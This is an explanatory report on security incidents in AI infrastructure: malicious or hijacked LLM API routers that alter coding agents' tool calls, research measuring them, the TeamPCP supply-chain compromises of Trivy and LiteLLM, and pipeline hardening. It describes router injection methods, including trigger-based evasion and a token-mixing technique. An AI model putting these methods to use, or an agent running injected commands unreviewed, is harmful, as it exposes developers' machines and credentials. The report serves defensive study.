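CVE-2026-84377, a LiteLLM flaw made public in August 2026, gave ordinary users a similar opportunity. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, any user with a login could redirect a request and make the gateway send its provider's key to a server the user chose. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check didn't look inside nested fields. The maintainers fixed the flaw in nine release lines, from 1.88.6 to 1.96.2.

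Both routes let an intruder steal keys. An intruder who gets the master key can also sign in as an administrator and change what the gateway returns.

### The measurement of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, made the first systematic attempt to find out how many routers tamper with the traffic they carry. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and independent online shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. The study concerns operators who may have been dishonest from the start, but an intruder who takes over an honest router can tamper with traffic in the same ways.

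The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a sandboxed coding agent to it. They gave the agent tasks that required shell commands, package installations and file changes. They ran every command that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, altered files and new processes. A separate analysis agent examined the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use a command or package controlled by an attacker.

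They also sent canaries (secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use) through the routers. Some were credentials for Amazon's cloud, and one was the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Preceded the use of an Amazon canary | 0 | 17 |
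| Preceded the emptying of the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

According to the paper on coding agents discussed below, this study found 18 routers that abuse credentials. That figure appears to be the sum of the 17 Amazon cases and the Ethereum case.

One of the two evasive routers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other was malicious only in projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A customer who tried either router with a few questions would have found nothing wrong. The count of nine may be too low, because other routers could have had triggers that the tests never set off.

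The count of 17 is less certain. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that a canary's later use doesn't show who took it, because any machine further along the chain could have leaked it. It also describes the routers as a convenience sample from a grey market, so 9 in 428 isn't an estimate of the rate among company gateways or well-known services. The paid group had only 28 routers. Even if they had been a random sample, one bad router would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

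Liu and colleagues ran two more studies to see how an honest router could expose its users. In the first, they leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

For the second study, the researchers set up poorly protected relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports over 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then built the decoys into working services. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without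 asking for approval. The users had no way of knowing that their work was passing through a decoy, and a criminal running the same relay could have altered their commands.

### What coding agents do with altered answers

A count of bad routers doesn't show whether an agent would act on an altered command. Liu and colleagues partly answered this by using a research proxy to send altered tool calls to four agent programs. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that at least 99.6% of the calls arrived in a valid form for both kinds of alteration tested. The test measured only compatibility, so a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the command.

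*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* follows the altered command through to its execution. The researchers built a test system called SIDEL, which records an agent's normal session with a model and then replays it with one response changed. Because a model may respond differently on each run, using a fixed recording makes it much easier to trace a difference in the agent's behavior to the alteration.

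The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They tried each call on three real programming tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per setup. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

The router altered responses in four ways, including the three levels below. A response $r$ has text the developer reads, $r^{\text{txt}}$, and tool calls the agent carries out, $r^{\text{act}}$. At level 1, the router discards both and returns only a malicious call. At level 2, it keeps the original response and appends the malicious call, which the text doesn't mention. At level 3, it also rewrites the text so that the malicious call seems like part of the work.

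Level 4 generates a new response one token at a time. At each step the router computes two sets of probabilities for the next token, $p^{-}$ from the genuine conversation and $p^{+}$ from a version that includes the attacker's instructions, and draws the token from the mixture

$$p = \alpha\, p^{+} + (1-\alpha)\, p^{-}, \qquad \alpha = 0.75.$$

If a token that begins the malicious call has a probability of 0.8 with the attacker's instructions and 0.001 without them, the mixture gives it about 0.6. The response reads naturally because the model wrote all of it. However, the router needs the model's full probabilities, which providers of closed models don't normally supply. Level 4 is therefore most realistic for a router that runs an open model itself.

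None of the four agents blocked any malicious calls at any level. The researchers had set the agents to run commands without approval, which helps explain this result, but the agents also blocked nothing in stricter modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so it has no effect on a call that the router adds afterwards. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router, which could also tamper with them.

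The researchers left out the mode in which a person approves each command, so their results don't show how often an attentive developer would notice a strange one.

In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in a tool that checks database code. On the fourth turn, the router added a command to download and run a script from the internet. The command had nothing to do with the bug, but the agent executed it without review.

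The alterations had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. With Claude Code and level 1 alterations, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi and Qwen models. A developer who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would probably not suspect anything.

Two defences on the developer's own machine blocked some of the malicious calls. A list of permitted websites and packages stopped between 31% and 44% of them, depending on the level, but at least 30% of the calls it blocked were harmless. Review by a second model, reached directly rather than through the router, did better. The best reviewer blocked 64% at level 1, and none blocked more than 52% at any other level. The reviewers never examined edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls.

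Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for a similar filter, which blocked all 1,000 of their malicious commands and only 1% of harmless ones. Their malicious commands all downloaded something from an unapproved site or installed an unapproved package, which is what the filter checks for. Many of SIDEL's calls did neither, such as those that wrote a bug into a file. When Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the filter and stored the malicious file on an approved site, the filter failed every time.

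The exact rates in SIDEL depend on three tasks and a hand-made set of attacks, and the researchers ran each combination only once. The failures have a more general explanation, which is that an agent receiving only the altered response has nothing to compare it with. Until providers sign their responses, a developer's best protections are to connect directly to the provider and to run the agent in a sandbox. If a router is unavoidable, a person should approve the agent's commands.

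### Tests of twenty relays

Wu and colleagues examined 20 relays from a more respectable part of the market. All of them offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, had an English interface and accepted credit cards or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers sent identical requests to the relays and to the official services, then repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

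The researchers looked for injected content by asking for code and installation instructions and checking the answers for misspelt packages, strange addresses and hidden commands. Automatic screening flagged some answers, but the researchers judged all of these harmless, so they confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. They had sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same few services, so the responses weren't really independent. If they had been, this result would put the true rate of confirmable injection below 0.09% with 95% confidence.

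This result is consistent with the nine bad relays that Liu and colleagues found. At a rate of 9 in 428, a random sample of 20 relays would contain no bad ones about two times in three. The requests also differed, because Liu and colleagues used a working agent and let it run the commands, while Wu and colleagues sent single questions and executed nothing. Those questions would not have triggered a relay that injects code only when an agent is running without approval.

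The relays did change other things. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls although the request had explicitly disabled them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and the official services returned none. All 30 named a function that did nothing, and no such calls appeared in the second round. Deliberate tampering could explain them, but so could a fault in translating between formats. Either way, an application should check each tool call against the permissions it gave before carrying it out.

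Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request. For one question, the official count was 36, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. The extra amount was almost constant and marked as cached, which could mean that the relay adds a long system prompt to every request or that it reports false counts. Six relays let customers see their balance, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of these six had reported extra tokens, so its customers were paying for input they hadn't sent.

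Answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. With so few relays, chance could produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The researchers tested 35 combinations of relay and model twice, and seven gained or lost a flag in the second round. A relay's answers could differ from the official model's because of a different model, an added prompt or a changed setting.

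### Would an intruder bother to change answers?

Evidence from break-ins mostly suggests that intruders want keys and computing time rather than control over a model's answers. The attacker on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy asked for cloud credentials first, and the one who targeted the LiteLLM database went straight to the tables of keys. Intruders on open Ray clusters mined cryptocurrency. Of the 428 routers, about twice as many were linked to misused credentials as injected malicious code. Keys are easy to sell, but an attacker profits from a false answer only if the right person acts on it.

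But decoys are poor places to look for altered answers, because they usually have no real users for an intruder to mislead. Theft is also easier to notice than tampering. A stolen key produces a bill or sets off a canary, while a customer who receives an altered answer sees plausible text and has no original to compare it with. The scarcity of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that tampering is rare.

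With coding agents, theft and alteration also go together, though the objection treats them as alternatives. A router can copy the secrets that pass through it, and by changing one command it can also run a program on the developer's computer to search for others. Stolen computing time can lead to alteration too, because when someone resells access through a hijacked relay, the buyers' conversations pass through a machine that a stranger controls.

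The objection is strongest for ordinary prose. None of these studies found a router that rewrote explanations or advice to mislead a reader, and the change to Grok's prompt probably came from an insider with a political purpose. An operator with limited time should therefore protect keys and tool calls first. The priorities are different for an assistant whose answers alone can influence financial decisions or votes, because an intruder could benefit from a false answer without stealing anything from the host.

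## How does a compromised build pipeline reach AI systems?

Serving hosts and gateways run software that other people publish, so an intruder can compromise them without breaking into them directly. Someone who controls the build pipeline for an engine or a gateway can put malicious code into the next version, and operators will install it themselves when they update.

### What a runner does

Developers keep most open-source AI software on GitHub, a site that stores code in projects called repositories. When someone changes the code, GitHub or a similar service starts a runner and gives it a list of steps called a workflow. The runner downloads the code and the libraries it depends on, runs tests, and checks for security flaws. For a release, it also builds the package and uploads it to a registry.

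Much of the code that runs in these steps comes from outside the project, including libraries and testing tools. The runner also holds the publishing secret, sometimes along with many others. Boost Security found more than 230 secrets within reach of a single LiteLLM job that ran security tests, although a few were only settings, such as version numbers. The job could reach passwords for publishing to PyPI and Docker Hub, which it didn't need for testing, as well as database addresses and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and about thirty other model providers.

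An intruder can do wider harm with a package's publishing password than with a key stolen from one shop's server, because the password lets them reach every organisation that installs the package.

### How intruders get into a pipeline

Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. Maintainers like to test proposals automatically before reading them, so the runner executes a stranger's code. GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from such tests, but workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` run with the project's own privileges (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*). If such a workflow runs the proposed code, a stranger can read the secrets before any maintainer looks at the proposal. Even the title of a pull request can be dangerous if the workflow inserts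 it into a command.

Version tags are another weakness. Workflows use ready-made steps, which GitHub calls actions, from other repositories. A workflow usually specifies an action's version with a tag such as 0.34.2. The tag is a label on one state of the code, and anyone with write access to the action's repository can move it to different code. Every workflow that uses the tag will then run the new code, even though nobody has edited the workflow.

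A malicious build step can also collect secrets that the workflow never gave it by reading the runner's memory. GitHub masks secrets in its logs, but the runner needs the real values and keeps them in memory. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), GitHub's own Linux runners let a job act as administrator without a password, and an administrator can read the memory of other programs.

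### The first breach of Trivy

Intruders used all of these weaknesses in the attacks of March 2026, which began with Trivy, a free scanner developed by Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws and passwords left in by mistake. Many projects run Trivy in their pipelines, often with broad access because it is a security tool.

Xakep's *Взлом Trivy. Как атака на сканер уязвимостей привела к эффекту домино* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, gives the most detailed account of the attack on Trivy. In late February an automated GitHub account called hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that exploited a pull_request_target workflow in Trivy's repository. The intruder obtained the token of aqua-bot, a service account with access to all of Aqua's open-source repositories, then deleted 178 Trivy releases and published a malicious VS Code extension. A criminal group called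 TeamPCP carried out the later attacks, but it isn't known whether the group ran hackerbot-claw or took over access that someone else had gained.

Aqua could have prevented this breach. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) reports that an automated scanner had identified the dangerous workflow months earlier. Nobody acted on that warning, which Xakep dates to November 2025.

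Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and began replacing its secrets, but the process took several days and Aqua didn't cancel all the old ones at once. If a project replaces one token on Monday and a second on Wednesday, an intruder who holds the second can use it on Tuesday to copy the replacement for the first. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as saying that the intruder could have kept access this way. Aqua doesn't claim to have proved this, but the intruder did come back with valid credentials.

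### The altered tags

On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the intruder moved nearly all the version tags of trivy-action, the action that runs Trivy in other projects' workflows. All the sources report that only one tag, 0.35.0, was not moved, but their counts differ slightly. The official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), gives 76 of 77 tags, while Boost Security and Xakep give 75 of 76. Aqua's own page gives 76 in its timeline and 75 in a technical description that seems to draw on outside researchers.

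According to the GitHub advisory, 0.35.0 escaped because a feature called immutable releases protected it. Aqua's technical description gives another reason, that the tag already pointed to the code the intruder was using as a base, so moving it would have been awkward and conspicuous. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the intruder had locked them after moving them. A project therefore shouldn't rely on the badge alone.

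The intruder gave each altered version the author, date and description of the original, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. The malicious code ran before the real scan, so developers still saw the usual report from Trivy and had little reason to suspect that the code had just copied their keys.

At the same time, the intruder used aqua-bot to start Trivy's release pipeline and publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. The runner downloaded the malicious source code during the build, so the code never appeared in the main branch of Trivy's repository. A reviewer of that branch would have found nothing wrong, and people who built Trivy from it got a clean program.

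Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC that day, but the altered trivy-action tags remained in place until early the next morning. On 22 March the intruder returned, published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The table shows how long the malicious software was available in each case.

| Malicious software | Date in March 2026 | Time available |
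|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 | About 3 hours |
| Tags of trivy-action | 19–20 | About 12 hours |
| Tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner | 19 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22–23 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 | 40 minutes to 3 hours, depending on the source |
| Telnyx, a library for telephone services | 27 | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) treats anyone who downloaded an affected image between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March as possibly exposed, which is more cautious than these separate periods suggest.

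### From Trivy to LiteLLM

TeamPCP now had credentials from projects that had run the compromised scanner. It attacked software from Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March and attacked LiteLLM the next day.

Dholakia and Jaff name three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. All its steps shared one environment, so a scanner could read secrets meant for the release step. The publishing passwords were permanent and were stored in that environment as plain variables. The pipeline also installed whichever version of Trivy was newest.

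How the theft happened is less certain. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, of the security company JFrog, write that LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded Trivy 0.69.4 and that the malware sent out the pipeline's credentials. But Boost Security checked the pipeline's logs and found the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March. The pipeline didn't use trivy-action either. A developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious scanner, but Boost Security calls the link to Trivy a working hypothesis. The logs are stronger evidence than the installation script, which shows only what could have happened.

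Accounts also conflict on how the malicious versions were published. Cyber Daily quotes the security company CloudSEK as saying that LiteLLM's own build produced and published them. LiteLLM says the intruder bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly to PyPI. Boost Security supports LiteLLM's account because it found no matching releases on GitHub. The difference affects the choice of defence, because checking whether a package came from the project's usual pipeline can detect a direct upload but not malware that the pipeline itself built.

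The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In 1.82.8 the intruder added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so any Python program on the machine would set off the malware, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko also found a back door that checked a server about every 50 minutes for further programs to run. On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware tried to install the back door on every machine.

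The intruder also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. At 12:49 UTC someone used it to close a public warning that a researcher had posted about the malware an hour earlier. Other accounts then buried the warning under comments such as "Thanks, that helped!", which made up 293 of the 334 replies. Many of those accounts had years of history and belonged to real developers, and Boost Security suspects that the intruders had stolen their logins too.

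### How long were the packages available?

LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's incident report lists 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and an alert to British health services from NHS Digital (2026) lists almost three hours.

PyPI's figure is the most credible of these. The registry has the records, and according to them the first complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, by which time a 40-minute window would already have closed. The number of downloads points the same way. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. Over 152 minutes the malicious downloads come to

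$$\frac{119{,}000}{152} \approx 783 \text{ per minute},$$

or about 46% of the normal rate. In 40 minutes they would have come to almost 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions together.

PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations accepted the newest version automatically. Operators who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified exact versions. Many of the 119,000 downloads probably came from pipelines that install the same packages repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations is much smaller.

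### How many organisations were exposed?

In August 2026 CloudSEK reported that the LiteLLM attack had exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 CI/CD pipelines. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* lists Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco among the companies. CloudSEK rates some of its matches as high-confidence, meaning that the data probably belongs to the named company. It doesn't claim to have proved that an intruder got into that company's systems or used its keys.

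According to The Hacker News (2026), CloudSEK built its dataset from about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, which it obtained from confidential sources. CyberInsider calls these files pipeline records. The number of distinct pipelines is probably far lower, because one pipeline can run many times a day and produce a new record each time. In a separate analysis of the data, Infostealers matched 118,829 runs to nearly 2,500 organisations, an average of about 48 runs each.

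The total is also several times the number of LiteLLM downloads. The code in 1.82.8 could run repeatedly on the same machine, which may explain part of the difference. The dataset may also include thefts made through Trivy.

The count of organisations could be too high or too low. CyberInsider notes that a record may name a developer's parent company when the affected machine belongs to a subsidiary, and that some records contain keys but nothing to identify their owner. If a match is correct, the attackers took data from a runner or another machine working for that organisation, but the stolen keys may have been useless or already cancelled.

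### Arrests

Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), police accuse them of belonging to TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* (Otto, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them. The charges include unauthorised modification of data and, for the younger man, dealing with the proceeds of crime. These are allegations, and investigators have not ruled out further arrests.

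The police estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials. Their estimate of the number of organisations is less than half of CloudSEK's count. The police were still examining seized data when they gave the figure, and they may have used different criteria for counting victims.

### The malicious Mistral package

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security, a software-security company, discovered a campaign they called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of those two was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library Python programs use to call models from the AI company Mistral.

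The malware in this campaign was a worm, a program that spreads itself. It stole publishing credentials from the machines it reached and infected the packages they gave access to. A developer who installed one infected package could then become the source of others. Journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), describes this cycle as the group's main method.

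The malware in mistralai ran when a program imported the library. An application that imported it would have exposed its Mistral API key to the malware. A machine that had only downloaded the library would have been safer than one with LiteLLM 1.82.8, whose malware ran without an import. The mistralai compromise didn't affect LiteLLM, because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's servers without using that library. The number of infected packages doesn't show how many AI applications imported the infected version of mistralai.

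Help Net Security lists Mistral among TeamPCP's alleged targets, but code alone is weak evidence of who was behind an attack. Krebs on Security reports that someone published the source code of the worm's third version in May, which gave other criminals a copy to use. Krebs on Security attributes the earlier Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 to TeamPCP, but Charlie Eriksen of Aikido sees no sign that TeamPCP was behind the original and believes the group cloned it later.

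### The GitHub campaign of November 2026

On 10 November an attacker began using thousands of stolen GitHub accounts to add a credential stealer to other people's workflows. The accounts could already write to the target repositories, so the attacker didn't have to rely on projects downloading a poisoned tool, as the Trivy attackers had.

The attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request to test whether each account could write to a repository. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), Aikido found these tests in 61,764 repositories. In most of them, nothing further happened or the stealer failed to run.

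SafeDep, another security company, counted 8,093 repositories that received malicious commits (saved changes to the code). Aikido counted at least 1,806 in which the stealer ran, and only this figure measures probable theft. The stealer seems to have run in a little over a fifth of the repositories that received it, but this ratio is rough because the two companies searched in different ways. A repository's settings or an account's limited permissions could prevent the stealer from running. Both companies could see only public repositories, and SafeDep searched only their main branches, so the true totals are probably higher.

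The attacker altered an existing workflow in 7,309 of the repositories SafeDep counted. In another 771, the attacker put the stealer in an installation script for npm packages, which could also run on a developer's computer. The attacker usually reversed the change within minutes, so a repository that looks clean today may still have had its secrets stolen.

iXBT's *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*, a Russian news report with slightly different counts, lists keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the targets. It also describes malicious code in a few published packages, though some of it wouldn't run on an ordinary installation. A stolen OpenAI key would let the attacker run models at the owner's expense. The stealer could also reach a project's cloud accounts, which for an AI company may hold the weights or run the serving hosts. Aikido hasn't explained how the attacker obtained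 the GitHub accounts.

### Hardening a pipeline

The easiest fix is to stop running untrusted code with privileges. PyPI's LiteLLM report advises projects to avoid the pull_request_target trigger and recommends Zizmor, a free tool that finds dangerous workflows. Such tools help only if someone acts on the results, as Aqua's ignored warning shows.

A workflow can pin an action to its hash, a long number that GitHub computes from the code and its history, instead of naming the action by a tag. Different code has a different hash, so moving a tag doesn't affect a pinned workflow. Most projects that had pinned trivy-action this way were safe on 19 March.

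Some projects that had pinned trivy-action were still exposed. Versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 fetched a second action, setup-trivy, by its tag. A project that had pinned one of these versions received a safe copy of trivy-action, which then downloaded a malicious copy of setup-trivy. A pin applies only to the action being pinned, so developers also have to check what that action downloads.

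For Python packages, the equivalent is a lock file that records each package's hash. A list of version numbers, such as the output of the `pip freeze` command, is weaker because it contains no hashes.

Pinning also keeps out security fixes. PyPI therefore suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore versions released less than, say, three days ago. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx within four hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. It wouldn't have stopped the altered trivy-action tags, which put new code under old version numbers and dates. Urgent security fixes have to bypass the cooldown, and some update tools let them through automatically.

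An individual operator gains by waiting before installing a new release, but if everyone waited three days, discoveries that depend on someone installing a bad release would come three days later. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch raised the first alarm about LiteLLM because the malware disrupted his own computer. Researchers also scan new packages without installing them on working machines, and a cooldown gives them time to do so. The risk of delayed discovery is a reason to fund such scanning.

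None of this would have kept the November attacker out of a repository. Pinning controls the outside code that a workflow loads, but that attacker used a legitimate account to rewrite the workflow itself.

**Disposable runners.** The service deletes some runners after a single job, so an intruder can't leave a back door on them that would affect later jobs. The same malware can do more on a permanent runner that a company operates itself. There, it searched over 50 locations on the disk for keys left by earlier jobs.

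Secrets can be stolen even from a temporary build machine, because the theft takes only seconds. The malware of 19 March read the memory of GitHub's temporary runners, and Trivy's malicious release also came from a temporary runner. Keeping secrets away from jobs that don't need them is more effective than relying on temporary machines. After the attack, LiteLLM began to separate its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments. A poisoned scanner in such a pipeline could still copy the source code, but not the publishing password.

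PyPI's Trusted Publishers system lets a project register its build pipeline with the registry. For each release, PyPI verifies the pipeline's identity and issues a short-lived token, so there is no permanent password for an intruder to steal and use later. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted the system after the attacks, and Akamai credits it with significantly reducing the risk of unauthorised publication.

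This doesn't help if the intruder controls the pipeline while it is running, because the registry will issue a valid token to the malicious job. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion into LiteLLM's release pipeline in October, seven months after the project began these reforms. A project can make such an attack harder by requiring a person to approve each release, unless the intruder has also taken over the approver's account.

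Short-lived cloud logins have a similar limit. According to iXBT, the November stealer tried to use them to create permanent keys in Amazon's cloud and to add its own credentials to applications in Microsoft's. This access would remain after the temporary login expired. A pipeline's cloud account should therefore have no permission to create keys or change who can log in.

Stolen secrets are useful to an intruder only if they leave the runner. Field Effect, a security company, recommends limiting the outbound connections that build and scanning systems can make. In the March attacks, the malware sent its data mainly to web addresses that imitated those of Aqua and LiteLLM. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked this channel. A list of known bad addresses would have been less useful, since the intruders had set these up for the attack.

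If its first connection failed, the Trivy malware could create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the encrypted secrets there. Most runners need access to GitHub, so a list of permitted addresses would let this traffic through. The upload required a personal token with broad rights, and the temporary token that GitHub gives each job by default would not have been enough. Projects that restrict outbound traffic should therefore also keep personal tokens out of their pipelines.

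## What does a leaked secret allow, and for how long?

A server accepts a stolen secret from a thief just as it would from the owner, so the damage depends on what the secret permits and whether the owner cancels it in time. Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* explains that developers often connect AI agents to company data with tokens that are stored in configuration files, don't expire quickly and work from any machine.

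### Sorting secrets by what they open

| Power | Typical secret | What a thief can do | Further secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying model use | A model provider's API key | Run models at the owner's expense | Usually none |
| Reading prompts and logs | The password to a gateway's log database | Copy conversations and documents | Keys that users pasted or software logged |
| Changing prompts or settings | A gateway's master key | Redirect requests or rewrite standing instructions | The providers' keys |
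| Replacing weights or datasets | A token with write access to a model repository | Give later downloaders a doctored model | Secrets on hosts that run code from the repository |
| Publishing software | A registry password, or a token that can start a release | Put malware on users' machines | Any secret on those machines |

Many secrets belong in several rows. A cloud credential may let its holder run models, read stored conversations and replace a weights file, depending on the permissions the owner gave it.

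Suppose the shop's assistant uses a provider key that can only request answers, with a spending limit of 500 euros a month. A thief can use up the 500 euros, which stops the assistant from working, but can't see customers' addresses. The master key to the shop's gateway is far more dangerous, because its holder can read the logs, send requests to a different model and access the provider keys.

The full reach of a secret $s$ therefore includes the reach of every other secret it leads to:

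$$R(s) = P(s) \cup \bigcup_{t \in E(s)} R(t).$$

For a secret $s$, $P(s)$ is everything that $s$ itself permits, and $E(s)$ is the set of other secrets that its holder can find by using those permissions. An operator who lists only $P(s)$ for each key can badly underestimate what a key to a minor internal tool allows.

Faulty software can also give a key more power than its owner intended. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-35029, that Check Point Research examined. Users with minimal privileges could use administrator functions, read files on the server and overwrite the administrator's credentials. Until the operator updated LiteLLM, an ordinary employee's key could do almost as much harm as the master key. Check Point advises operators to test whether limited accounts can exceed their privileges.

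### From a leaked master key to a malicious release

LiteLLM's October incident began with a key of this kind. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository on 27 May 2026. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of its Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents.

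The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. Overwriting a commit removes it from the repository's visible history, but GitHub can still show the old version to anyone who knows its identifier, and a stranger may already have copied it.

On 10 October, 136 days later, an intruder used the key to enter the Agent Platform. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. Opening pull requests requires only limited access, but this token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave the intruder full control of every repository.

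At about 22:11 UTC that evening, the intruder added code to throwaway branches of two repositories. The code started workflows that sent the intruder the GitHub tokens of two engineers. Minutes later the intruder deleted the records of both runs.

According to LiteLLM's timeline, on 21 October the intruder overrode the protection on the release code and changed the pipeline to build from Berri-AI/litellm, a copycat of the real BerriAI/litellm. The intruder then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the Docker images followed seven minutes later.

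Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, as one of the March versions had. It searched for cloud credentials and the login files of coding assistants, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read provider keys from LiteLLM gateway databases. A key to one internal tool had led, in four steps, to this attack on other companies' secrets.

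In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) cites a count by Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, of about 49,000 downloads. He writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. As in March, the number of victims may be much smaller than the number of downloads.

LiteLLM first gave a different explanation, saying on 21 October that it believed the intruder had found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway that was open to the internet. Two days later it said parts of this account were wrong or incomplete, but early news reports, such as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, still contain it. The later explanation also relies on LiteLLM's own investigation, and the intruder had deleted some of the records.

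### Why the hardening after March didn't help

LiteLLM did a lot of work on its release process after the March attack. IT-Administrator reports that releases began going through a private repository and PyPI's Trusted Publishers system. The company signed its Docker images and made their tags immutable, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. LiteLLM also hired Veria Labs, a security firm, to audit the gateway's code.

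These measures mostly addressed the weaknesses exposed in March. Trusted Publishers gave no protection once the intruder had used the owner's token to alter the pipeline that was allowed to publish. Immutable tags protect existing versions, but the intruder released a new one. The signature was valid because the company's own pipeline had produced it. An audit of the gateway couldn't reveal that someone had forgotten to revoke a key.

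The rule about the laptop might have stopped the release. Normally an authorised engineer started a release and the special account approved it. Earlier that week, to deliver bug fixes to customers more often, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them.

A rule requiring two engineers protects a release only if two people take part. GitHub checks tokens, and one intruder held both engineers' tokens. The old rule wasn't a perfect defence, since the owner of a GitHub organisation can usually change its approval settings, but the intruder would have needed to take that extra step and might have been discovered. The intruder had held the tokens since 10 October and published only after the company relaxed the rule. This may mean that the rule had been an obstacle, though LiteLLM doesn't say so.

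### What LiteLLM changed

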